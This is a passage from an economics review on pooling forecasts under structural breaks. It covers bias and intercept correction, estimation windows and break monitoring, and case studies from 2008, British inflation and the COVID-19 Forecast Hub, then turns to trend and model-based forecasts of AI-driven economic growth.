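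Bias correction removes the gain from pooling because that gain came from biases that offset each other. The linear trend had been too low by 2.1 on average and the exponential trend too high by 1.1. In 1955, 1961 and 1964, the two errors had opposite signs before the correction and the same sign after it. Once both forecasts were corrected, giving the linear trend any positive weight increased the squared errors.

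Hendry and Clements point out that a regression that estimates pooling weights and includes an intercept in effect corrects each forecast for bias and then combines them. The fair comparison is therefore with bias-corrected individual forecasts, but researchers usually compare the pool with uncorrected ones, so some reported gains from pooling may come from bias correction.

Pooling still helps a little after differencing. The best average is about 5% better than the differenced exponential trend alone, and even equal weights, which need no hindsight, give about 57.

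The utilities data suit these corrections because the linear trend's errors grew gradually and kept the same sign for years. After an abrupt shift, the average past error changes too slowly to help much. If growth jumps from 2% to 5% after 40 steady years, the first error is 3 points, but the average error is still less than 0.1 points.

Forecasters therefore often add only the latest error to the forecast, a method called intercept correction. Adding the full 3-point error to the 40-year average of 2% gives 5%, the same forecast as the no-change rule. Adding half gives 3.5%, almost exactly the equal-weight pool of the long average and the no-change rule. So for these two forecasts, pooling and partial intercept correction are nearly the same procedure, and they lose nearly the same amount of accuracy in quiet years. Hendry and Clements argue more generally that adding a second forecast to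 a pool acts like an intercept correction to the first.

### Correcting the pool

A forecaster can also average several forecasts and then correct the average. Liu and Vasnev (2026) tried this in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* on Bates and Granger's opening airline example. Two forecasts of monthly passenger miles in 1953 had MSFEs of 196 and 188, and their average had an MSFE of 150. The average's errors had a correlation of about 0.54 with the previous month's, so each error helped to predict the next. Adding half of the previous month's error to the average reduced the MSFE by a further 31%, to 103. Averaging alone had reduced it by 20% from that of the better single forecast.

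The correction reduced April's error from 20 to 9.5 because the March forecast had also been far too low. The run of low forecasts had ended by May, so the correction changed that month's error from −3 to −13.

A short calculation shows when such a correction helps. Suppose that the errors average zero and that successive errors have a correlation of r. Adding a fraction c of the latest error multiplies the MSFE by

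1 + c² − 2cr.

When c is ½, this equals 1.25 − r, so the correction helps only if r is above 0.25. For the airline data, the formula gives 0.71, close to the actual ratio of 0.69.

A break can move r across this threshold in either direction. Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasts over 120 periods and changed the persistence of their errors halfway through, without telling the forecaster. The table shows the corrected average's MSFE after the break, relative to the uncorrected average's.

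| Correlation of successive errors in the two forecasts | Adding half the latest error | Adding a fraction estimated from all past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Falls from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 |

The correction nearly halves the MSFE when errors become more persistent but raises it by 11% when they become less persistent. Estimating the fraction makes both results worse because errors from the old regime still affect the estimate.

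The breaks in this simulation change only how long errors last, and the errors average zero in both regimes. After a location shift, a slowly adapting model makes a run of errors with the same sign, so this kind of break should resemble the favourable case, at least until the model catches up.

Liu and Vasnev also corrected the average forecast from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1969 to 2025, leaving out 2020 to 2022. Adding half the latest error reduced the root mean squared forecast error, the square root of the MSFE, by about 15% for output and industrial production and 14% for unemployment, but did not help with inflation. However, this correction used the error for the quarter in which the survey takes place, and the official figure for that quarter comes out only later. When they used the latest error that forecasters could have known, adding even the best fraction of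 it reduced the root mean squared forecast error by only 1% for unemployment and hardly at all for the other variables.

The gains were also small, at 3% or less, for forecasts four quarters ahead, even with the more recent errors. The method therefore seems most useful for frequent, short-range forecasts when the data arrive quickly.

### How much old data to use

A forecaster can also re-estimate the model on recent data instead of correcting its forecasts. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that keeping some data from before the break can make the forecasts more accurate. Old data bias the estimates but make them less noisy, and when there are few new data, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

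The simplest case is a forecaster who estimates mean growth from the v years since a break and the last k years before it. If the mean shifted by d percentage points and annual growth has a standard deviation of one point, the MSFE is

1 + (k/(k + v))² × d² + 1/(k + v).

The second term is the squared bias from the old years, and the third is the noise in the estimated mean, which shrinks as the sample grows. The MSFE is lowest when old years make up 1/(2vd²) of the sample. If that expression is 1 or more, the forecaster should use all the data.

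The next table applies the formula five years after a shift, when the forecaster also has 40 years of older data.

| Old years used | MSFE after a shift of half a point | MSFE after a shift of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 2.39 |
| 40 | 1.22 | 8.13 |

After the small shift, keeping three years of old data gives the best forecast, although even using all 40 does little harm. After the large shift, any old data make the forecast worse. Pesaran and Timmermann prove more generally that the best share of old data is higher when the break is small or recent, or when the outcome became more variable after it.

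Using this result requires knowing the date and size of the break, and both are hard to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on simulated series in which an outcome depends on its own past and on one other variable. The table shows some of their results for series of 100 periods with a break after the 75th. The numbers are MSFEs relative to that of a model estimated on all the data.

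| Type of break | Only data after the estimated break | Estimated best share of old data | Average over many windows, no break date needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Small change in the other variable's effect | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Large change in the other variable's effect | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Larger shocks, same equation | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.04 |

How the methods rank depends on whether the forecaster can find the break. A large break is easier to date, so discarding the old data works best, but after a small one the average that ignores the date does better. In both cases, the method that tries to include the ideal share of old data does slightly worse than discarding them, because it also needs an estimate of the break's size.

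In these simulations, the coefficients change but the long-run mean of the outcome does not, so the results may understate how much old data harm a forecast after a location shift, such as the 3-point shift above.

A forecaster might also decide not to react to a break. Standard tests check whether a model's parameters have changed. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) proposes a test of whether they have changed enough for a model estimated only on the newer data to forecast better than one estimated on all the data. In the example with five new years and 40 old ones, the shift would have to exceed about 0.47 points, so a shift of half a point barely qualifies. This test requires stronger evidence to justify discarding old data. If the break date is known, the 5% threshold for the test statistic rises from the usual 3.84 to 7.00.

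In a large set of US macroeconomic and financial series, Boot and Pick found that a standard test indicates two to three times as many breaks as actually matter for forecasting. Reacting only to the breaks that matter gave a substantially lower average mean squared forecast error than reacting to every break the standard test found.

### Averaging one model over many windows

A forecaster who is unsure how much past data to use can also pool forecasts based on different amounts of it, as in the last column of the simulation table. The forecaster estimates the same model on the latest 10 observations, the latest 11 and so on up to the full sample, and averages the forecasts. Recent data get more weight because the newest observation is in every window and the oldest is in only one, so the forecaster doesn't need to estimate the break date.

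Suppose mean growth rises to 5% after 40 years at 2%, and the forecaster averages the forecasts from every window, from one year to the full record. The average forecast is 2.3% one year after the shift and 3.5% ten years after it, compared with 2.07% and 2.6% for the full-sample mean. Averaging across windows therefore adapts faster than the full-sample mean but much more slowly than the no-change rule.

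In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick prove that after a break in the mean, averaging forecasts from estimation windows of different lengths always gives a smaller bias than a single forecast from the longest window. They also calculate the effect on the mean squared forecast error with 100 observations, ten of them after the break, and a variance of 1. Averaging lowers the error by about 0.31 if the mean has shifted by one standard deviation, and raises it by less than 0.01 if the mean has not shifted. But a forecaster with plenty of data since the break does best by using only those data.

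They also tested window averaging on weekly returns of futures on 20 stock indices, with data up to November 2008. Its root mean squared forecast error was about 3% lower than that of a method that estimated the latest break and used only the data after it. The difference was statistically significant for 40% to 45% of the indices, depending on the version.

Window averaging reduced the root error by 3.1% to 3.2%, but simply using all the data reduced it by 3.0%, so most of the gain came from not throwing data away. Window averaging was not significantly better than using all the data for any of the 20 indices. Weekly stock returns are also a weak test of any method for handling shifts in the mean, because they are so noisy that even a perfect estimate of their mean would barely improve a forecast.

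### Monitoring for a break

Window averaging gives up very little accuracy in quiet periods. A forecaster can avoid this loss by using all the data until there is evidence of a break, an approach economists call monitoring. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) tested it in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*.

A forecaster can watch for a break by keeping a running total of one-period-ahead forecast errors. While nothing changes, positive and negative errors largely cancel and the total stays fairly close to zero. After a location shift, the errors tend to have the same sign and the total moves steadily away from zero. When it crosses a set boundary, the forecaster concludes that a break has occurred. Because a forecaster who checks every quarter has many chances of a false alarm, the boundary must be set far from zero, and a real break may go unnoticed for some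 time.

After the alarm, the forecaster still has almost no data from the new regime. In their simulations, Eklund and colleagues waited five periods, estimated a second model on the data since the alarm, and then raised its weight steadily from zero to one. This alternative to pooling therefore also combines forecasts from two models during the transition.

Monitoring reacts slowly to a break, which limits its gains. In simulations with one break, monitoring reduced the root mean squared error by 18% when the shift in the model's intercept was largest, compared with 42% for a model that always used only the last 20 observations. When there was no break, monitoring did not raise the error, while the short window raised it by 9%.

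Eklund and colleagues then applied the methods to 94 British and 97 US quarterly series, forecasting each from its own previous value. The table gives each method's average root mean squared error relative to that of the same model estimated on all past data. "Slow discounting" gives each observation 5% less weight than the one after it. "Fast discounting" averages forecasts made with discount rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

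| Series and period | Monitoring | Last 40 quarters only | Average over windows | Slow discounting | Fast discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–99 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 1.054 |
| UK, 2000–08 | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.903 | 0.914 | 1.029 |
| US, 1975–86 | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 1.043 | 1.221 |
| US, 1986–97 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 1.145 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.952 | 0.984 | 1.307 |

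Averaging over windows is best or joint best in four of the five rows, but in the US from 1975 to 1986 every method did worse than using all the data. This is probably because the US series had fewer breaks. A standard test run afterwards found breaks in 33 of the British series and only 6 of the US ones.

Monitoring gained little on average but was unlikely to do much harm. For the British series in the 1990s, its root error was at worst 5% above that of the full-sample model, compared with 52% for the 40-quarter window. A forecaster who has to defend each forecast might reasonably prefer monitoring for this reason.

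Eklund and colleagues also averaged the forecasts from the other methods except monitoring. This average did not have the lowest mean error in any of the five periods. All these forecasts came from the same simple model and differed only in how they used the data, so a variable missing from one was missing from all. Pooling different models may protect against more kinds of break.

### Before the first error

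These methods all rely on data that arrive after the break. Corrections need a forecast error, shorter windows need observations from the new regime, and monitoring usually needs several errors before it raises an alarm. Pesaran and Timmermann, and Pesaran and Pick, derive their results assuming that no break occurs in the forecast period. Pesaran and Timmermann note that without this assumption, the forecaster would have to consider what the parameters might be after such a break.

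The advantage of pooling different models here is that opposite biases can partly cancel in the first forecast after a shift, before there is any error to correct. This can happen if one of the models includes the variable that moved, as in the investment and exports example. But pooling, like the other methods, can't protect against a shift that comes after the forecast.

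## How pools fared in 2008, in 2020 and in the inflation that followed

Much of the evidence for pooling comes from long records that mix quiet years with turbulent ones. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on individual predictors were unstable over time and across countries. On average they were worse than an autoregression, but combinations of them often beat the autoregression.

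An average can beat a benchmark that its members fail to beat. If n unbiased forecasts all have the same mean squared forecast error (MSFE), V, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average has an MSFE of

V × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Suppose that each of 30 forecasts has an MSFE 10% above that of the benchmark autoregression and that r is 0.85. The MSFE of their average is then 1.1 × 0.855, or 0.94, times the benchmark's, which is about 6% lower.

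The most successful combinations, such as the simple average, responded least to the forecasts' recent performance. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain in a stationary environment, meaning one without breaks, because past accuracy should then be a useful guide to the weights. It is easier to explain if predictors keep gaining and losing their usefulness. But the result summarises a long record, so it is weak evidence of how well a pool did in the quarters when a break occurred.

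### Two structural models through the financial crisis

In 2008, many forecasting models lacked financial frictions, which make the cost of borrowing depend on the financial health of borrowers. In a model with these frictions, loans become more expensive and investment falls when lenders expect more defaults. Without them, trouble in credit markets affects a model's forecasts only after output or inflation has already changed.

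In *Dynamic prediction pools*, Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016) pooled probability forecasts of output growth and inflation from two dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, one with financial frictions and one without. They used data from 1992 to 2011 and let the weights change over time. The weights varied a great deal. The model with frictions forecast better in periods of financial distress and worse in tranquil ones, so neither model should have had most of the weight throughout. In a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Del Negro and colleagues wrote that they wanted weights that can change because a model that worked well in some periods may not work well in others.

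A pool can't shift weight to a better model until forecasters can score its forecasts. Suppose the model with frictions scores 0.2 log points a quarter worse than the other model in calm times and 1 point a quarter better in a crisis. Suppose also that the pool uses Fixed Share, a rule that moves a little weight back to each model every period, with a share of 2%. In a long calm, the weight on the model with frictions settles at about 10%. It rises to 24% after one crisis quarter, 47% after two and 70% after three. With one-quarter-ahead forecasts, the pool would give that model most of the weight within nine months. With year-ahead forecasts, the first informative score arrives a year after the model begins to forecast better, and the weight passes one half six months later. That total delay of 18 months is as long as the US recession that began in December 2007.

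A small weight on the model with frictions before the crisis would have given some protection in the first quarters, but only if the forecaster already had that model in the pool. Del Negro and colleagues chose their two models after the crisis had shown which mechanism mattered. A forecaster in 2006 would have had to choose among many mechanisms that might matter later, including some that still have not. The exercise is good evidence that a pool can shift weight to the right mechanism, but much weaker evidence that a forecaster would have included that mechanism in advance.

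Geweke and Amisano's equal-weight pool of three models had an average log score 4.2 points a quarter worse in 2008–10 than in 1985–2007. All three models had deteriorated by more than 4 points, and averaging could not recover much of a loss they shared.

### British inflation before and after 2020

Inflation after the pandemic is a more recent test. Chen and colleagues pooled three forecasts of monthly British consumer price inflation, from one to 24 months ahead:

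- The univariate forecast uses only past inflation and its seasonal pattern.
- The macro forecast uses 36 economic and financial series, such as wages, energy prices and exchange rates.
- The micro forecast uses the distribution of individual price changes in shops, summarised from around 90,000 price quotes in a typical month.

A machine-learning method based on decision trees produces the macro and micro forecasts. All three models use at most the latest ten years of data, and a version of Fixed Share sets the weights. The combined forecasts start in January 2007. The table gives mean absolute errors, in percentage points of monthly inflation, for 2015–19 and 2020–24.

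| Months ahead | Univariate, 2015–19 | Pool, 2015–19 | Univariate, 2020–24 | Macro, 2020–24 | Micro, 2020–24 | Pool, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.139 | 0.392 | 0.361 | 0.358 | 0.344 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.147 | 0.427 | 0.422 | 0.340 | 0.351 |
| 12 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.416 | 0.412 |
| 24 | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.581 | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.427 |

In the quiet years of 2015–19, the macro and micro forecasts were both less accurate than the univariate one at all 24 horizons. Even so, the pool of all three was only 1.2% less accurate than the univariate forecast on average, and never more than 9% less accurate. After 2020 the pool beat the univariate forecast at every horizon, by 16% on average, and beat all three of its members at 13 of the 24 horizons.

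Pooling gave only partial protection, though. The pool's errors were about two and a half times as large in 2020–24 as in 2015–19, while the univariate forecast's were roughly three times as large. At the 12-month horizon, pooling reduced the error by less than 3%.

The timing of the gains matters more than their average size. Chen and colleagues found that neither the univariate nor the micro forecasts made 12 months ahead captured the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022. For 2023, when inflation was falling, the univariate forecast was for inflation to stay high, while the micro forecast was for a gradual decline, and the pool moved towards the micro forecast. Those 2023 forecasts were made in 2022, when the surge was already in the data, so the micro forecast helped to predict only how the shock would fade.

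The weights could not have moved much faster, for two reasons. First, a forecaster setting weights in January 2022 for a 12-month-ahead forecast can use errors only for months up to January 2022, and those errors come from forecasts made in January 2021 or earlier. Second, Chen and colleagues chose a slow learning rate. If one model's error is 0.1 points smaller than another's every month for a year, their rule raises the better model's weight relative to the other's by only about 80%, even before Fixed Share moves some of the weight back.

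The weight on the micro forecast changed much less at long horizons than at short ones. After 2020, its average rose from 21% to 41% for forecasts six months ahead, but only from 32% to 36% at 12 months, and it fell slightly at the longest horizons. This is partly because the rule keeps redistributing 2% of the weight each month while the forecaster waits for the outcome. With three models, each is guaranteed at least 7% of the weight at 12 months and 13% at 24 months. So at the longer horizons, the micro forecast's contribution came mostly from the weight it already had.

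The macro forecast contributed most of the pool's advantage. Judging by the published errors, a pool of only the univariate and macro forecasts beat the univariate forecast by about 13% on average after 2020. Adding the micro forecast reduced the remaining error by 2.9%, and by up to 9.5% at some horizons. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the gain came from a fairly conventional second model, because a large gain from one unusual source of data would be hard to repeat in the next break.

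Chen and colleagues also put all the predictors into a single model, which Hendry and Clements would expect to do better than pooling the forecasts. It did worse than the pool, by roughly 20% on average before 2020 and 4% afterwards, although it did better at the four longest horizons. With 158 predictors, their lags and only ten years of monthly data, the single model probably fitted a lot of noise.

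The choice of forecasts for the pool benefited from hindsight, which makes the pool look better prepared than a real forecaster might have been. The weights used only past data, but the tests that Chen and colleagues used to admit the macro and micro forecasts drew on data up to November 2024. Someone who ran the same tests at the end of 2019, after five years in which both forecasts had been less accurate than the univariate one at every horizon, might well have left them out. The pool would then have had nothing to shift its weight to.

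### Epidemic models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The largest test of forecast pools during real shifts comes from epidemiology. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined weekly probability forecasts from research teams. Some teams modelled how policy and behaviour affect the spread of infection, while others assumed that current trends would continue. The Hub is therefore the closest available parallel to a pool of mechanistic and trend forecasts of economic growth.

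Epidemics also have many more turning points than economic growth does. The case forecasts covered three large upswings in about 17 months: the winter wave of 2020–21, the Delta wave and the start of the Omicron wave. That makes about 150 upturns across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, though they were far from independent because neighbouring states tend to have waves together. The US economy has had only about a dozen recessions since 1945, and most of those were not lasting breaks.

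The pooled forecast of COVID-19 deaths was more accurate than every model that contributed to it. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, evaluated 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, in 55 locations. Accuracy varied widely from one model to another and within the same model's record, but the pool was more consistent.

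Forecasting cases was harder. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts, one to four weeks ahead, made between July 2020 and December 2021. It compared them with a baseline whose central forecast for each of the next four weeks is the latest weekly count, much like the no-change rule for growth. The main measure was the weighted interval score, which rewards forecast ranges that are narrow but still contain the outcome as often as they should (*The influence of ensemble size and composition*). Lower scores are better.

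Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the country as a whole. The Hub's pool beat it at both levels. The only entry that clearly outperformed the pool was itself a combination of three machine-learning models, whose weights its makers chose by hand each week. It stopped forecasting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

The pool kept its ranking when cases changed direction. Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases, and the pool scored better than the baseline in all four. But its ranges were far too narrow when users most needed them. A 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but as the winter wave began in November 2020, the pool's ranges for states and territories did so less than half the time, even one week ahead. Forecasts did as badly during the growth phases of the Delta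 and Omicron waves. In the last case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the pool's 95% range in most locations at every horizon.

The errors followed the pattern that a location shift causes. Teams generally forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. They forecast increases most often for weeks in which the epidemic was peaking. In many of the worst periods, the pool correctly forecast that cases would probably rise or fall but greatly underestimated how fast.

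Pools elsewhere had similar trouble timing turning points. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, which covers 2020 to 2022, the combined forecasts tended to be too low at the start of a wave and too high at its peak. *Predicting COVID-19 and Respiratory Illness* reports that most pools for the US military health system in 2022–23 put the peak two to six weeks too late.

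Lopez and colleagues could not determine which features of the models mattered, because teams described their methods only briefly and changed them along the way. The Hub's record therefore should not be credited to its mixture of mechanistic and statistical models. Even among the mechanistic models, few accounted for changes in people's behaviour, the main cause of the turns. Only three of the 26 case models they evaluated assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

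### How the Hub combined its forecasts

The Hub's pool gave less protection against rare outcomes than a linear pool would have. For each quantile, such as the value that cases have a 97.5% chance of staying below, the Hub took the median of the teams' figures. This keeps one absurd forecast from distorting the pool, but it also removes a correct warning from a single team.

Suppose nine teams submit the forecast of the 2% growth model from the earlier example, and a tenth submits that of the 6% model. A linear pool with equal weights gives growth above 8% a probability of 1.7%. Taking the median at each quantile reproduces the forecast of the nine, which puts that probability at 0.13%. The tenth forecast has no effect on the median, so the linear pool's guarantee doesn't hold for this method.

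In the Australian pool, one highly uncertain model that was still consistent with the data made the combined range for Victoria on 15 March 2022 extremely broad. A health official may find such a broad range hard to use, but it at least shows that very different outcomes were possible under one of the models.

The baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling, even though its central forecast was always flat. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider ranges. Forecasters who can't tell when a trend will turn can still make their ranges wide enough to allow for it, but most teams' ranges were too narrow.

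From February 2021 the Hub also ran a pool that weighted teams by past accuracy, but it did no better than the unweighted median. Lopez and colleagues suggest this was because the record was too short and too many teams joined and left. The US influenza forecasting programme, FluSight, also relies on an unweighted median, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*.

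### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

The same Hub pooled forecasts of both deaths and cases, and comparing them helps to distinguish protection during a break from protection after it. People usually die weeks after infection, and their infections tend to appear in the case counts first, so forecasters of deaths could see a jump in cases before deaths rose. Nearly all the death models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated used case data. Forecasters of cases had no equally clear early signal.

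In the investment and exports example, the exports model helped the pool only if exports had already shifted by the time of the forecast. Forecasters of deaths could often see that cases had already shifted, while forecasters of cases usually had no such early signal. Lopez and colleagues make a similar comparison with forecasts of hospital admissions in France, which also used case data and did well.

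Results from Germany and Poland between October 2020 and April 2021 fit this explanation. According to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, pooled forecasts of deaths clearly improved on simple baselines, but pooled forecasts of cases did not beat the baseline three and four weeks ahead. In autumn 2020, governments were changing restrictions quickly, and most models predicted the effect on cases poorly.

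The early signal is probably only part of the explanation. Case counts also depended on how many people took tests and on changing definitions of a case, which would have made them harder to forecast even without sharp turns.

Economists have something like the case counts when they estimate growth in the current quarter, which is called nowcasting. Some figures on trade, production and prices come out before the official growth figure. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) applied machine-learning models to about seventy such variables for Singapore and tested them on the quarters from 2017 to mid-2023, including the pandemic. The better kinds of model typically reduced errors by 40% to 60% compared with standard benchmarks, and combining the strongest models reduced them further. But the test covers only 26 quarters, and nowcasting during a collapse in output doesn't require predicting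 it in advance.

Pooling gave little warning in any of these episodes of a turn that had not yet appeared in the data. A pool gave useful protection during a break when another variable had moved first and at least one member used it, as with COVID-19 deaths. Without such a signal, as with British inflation in 2021 and COVID-19 cases at the start of a wave, most of the benefit came later, when the models disagreed about how the shock would develop. The Hub's teams saw new counts every week, so even after badly missing a turn they could correct the next forecast while the wave was still growing. Growth forecasters get new figures only every quarter, so they would wait much longer for the same evidence.

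## Trend and mechanistic forecasts of AI-driven growth

As of late 2026, forecasts of growth with AI range from about 2% to more than 20% a year, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different things. One forecast may be for US output over five years, another for world output in a single year, and a third for only the growth that AI adds.

### Forecasts that stay near the trend

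US output grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and a pure extrapolation would continue that rate. Most official and bank forecasts are lower. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists nine for 2025–29, made in 2025 and early 2026. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and Goldman Sachs. The ninth, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is 2.8%. Two forecasts for 2045–49 are 1.3% and 1.6%.

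These forecasts are judgements about the causes of growth, although they end up close to the trend. The CBO, for example, makes a separate assumption about total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Its February 2026 baseline was the first to include a specific boost from AI, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The CBO still does not expect a boom. According to Ma's *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* (2026), its director said in October that it was "probably not plausible" that growth alone could steady the US debt, which would require growth of 5% to 6% a year.

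Karger and colleagues also surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, between October 2025 and February 2026. Each gave a forecast of US growth, and another for a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. The table gives the medians.

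| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, but a higher probability would hardly have changed their forecast. If medians combine roughly as averages do, an overall forecast of 2.5% and a rapid-case forecast of 3.3% imply about 2.4% in the other scenarios. Doubling the probability of rapid progress to 28% would then add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall forecast. So the economists stay near the trend mainly because they expect even very capable AI to have a limited effect on output. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about the economic effects of capable AI than about how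 soon it would arrive.

Their most common reason was slow adoption, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, lower immigration and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

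The rapid-case figure for 2025–29 is a weak guide to the effects of such AI, because most of that period comes before AI reaches the capabilities in the scenario. The forecast for 2045–49 is a better guide, but the economists were much less certain about it, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%. The survey closed in February 2026, so it does not reflect AI progress since then.

### How automation speeds up growth in a model

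In a standard growth model, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing gains, because each worker can use only so many machines. The number of workers grows slowly. If AI can do the work, firms can add to the workforce by buying chips, and this limit disappears. Trammell and Korinek describe this as capital that can "self-replicate" in their review of the theoretical literature.

A small example shows the feedback. Suppose that 100 people each produce one unit of output a year, and that an AI worker does the same job just as well. The economy spends 20% of its output on AI workers, which cost one unit each, and 10% of them wear out every year. In the first year, output of 100 buys 20 AI workers. In the second year, output of 120 buys another 24, while 2 wear out, so the workforce grows to 142. Growth starts at 20% a year and gradually falls to

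share of output invested / cost of an AI worker − share that wears out = 0.2/1 − 0.1 = 10%.

The result is very sensitive to the cost per AI worker. At two units, growth eventually falls to zero, and at half a unit it settles at 30%.

This feedback alone produces fast growth that does not keep accelerating. Growth accelerates if AI workers also do research that makes themselves cheaper or more productive, because each round of investment then buys more than the last. Trammell and Korinek describe such capital as able to "self-improve".

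Research usually gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so the acceleration continues only if the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) expresses this condition as a ratio, r, that must exceed 1. It cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about 18 months. Economic output, however, could respond much more slowly than AI progress.

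*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a model of the world economy that includes both kinds of feedback. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software, which together determine how much effective computing power is available. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each one. The extra output then pays for further investment.

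Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default model settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

### Tasks that stay scarce

If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks limit output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that whatever is essential but hard to improve may constrain growth. For example, an architect with unlimited free drawings still needs a building site and bricklayers.

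How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If a share s of tasks becomes free and unlimited and nothing else changes, output rises to

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. People whose tasks AI has taken over can also move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s). The table gives the resulting ceilings on output, as multiples of its old level.

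| Share of tasks that AI makes free | σ = 0.2, displaced people stop working | σ = 0.2, they move to other tasks | σ = 0.5, displaced people stop working | σ = 0.5, they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 17.8 | 10.0 | 100 |

The lowest figure for 50%, a gain of 19%, happens to match an illustration by the growth economist Charles Jones. According to Conversable Economist (2026), Jones calculated that replacing all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, might raise output by that much over a few decades.

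Output can grow very fast before it reaches a ceiling, so the speed of automation matters as much as the ceiling. If σ is 0.5 and 30% of tasks become free to perform, output can double as long as displaced people find other work. At 20% growth a year, the economy would take almost four years to reach that ceiling. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, so the model predicts fast growth even though it accounts for scarce tasks.

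In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that speed from history and get a far slower acceleration. They measured how automation contributed to past US productivity growth, then projected the process forward with AI automating both production and research. In their projection, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Annual growth is about 0.2 percentage points higher over the first 20 years and 0.7 points higher over the next 20. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year in every version of the model.

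Jones and Tonetti call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated in the past. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that little in the model is specific to AI. The objection seems fair, because if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, a model fitted to earlier machines will forecast too little growth, for the same reason that a trend forecast would.

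### Adjustment costs and slow adoption

Growth also depends on how fast firms can build data centres and put AI to use. GATE includes adjustment costs, which make investment more expensive the faster capital grows. Even so, its default forecast for 2027 is 23% growth, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

Three changes to the model were intended to slow the growth it predicts. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and therefore invest less. In the second, investors do not know how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. In the third, people never move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three changes, world output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

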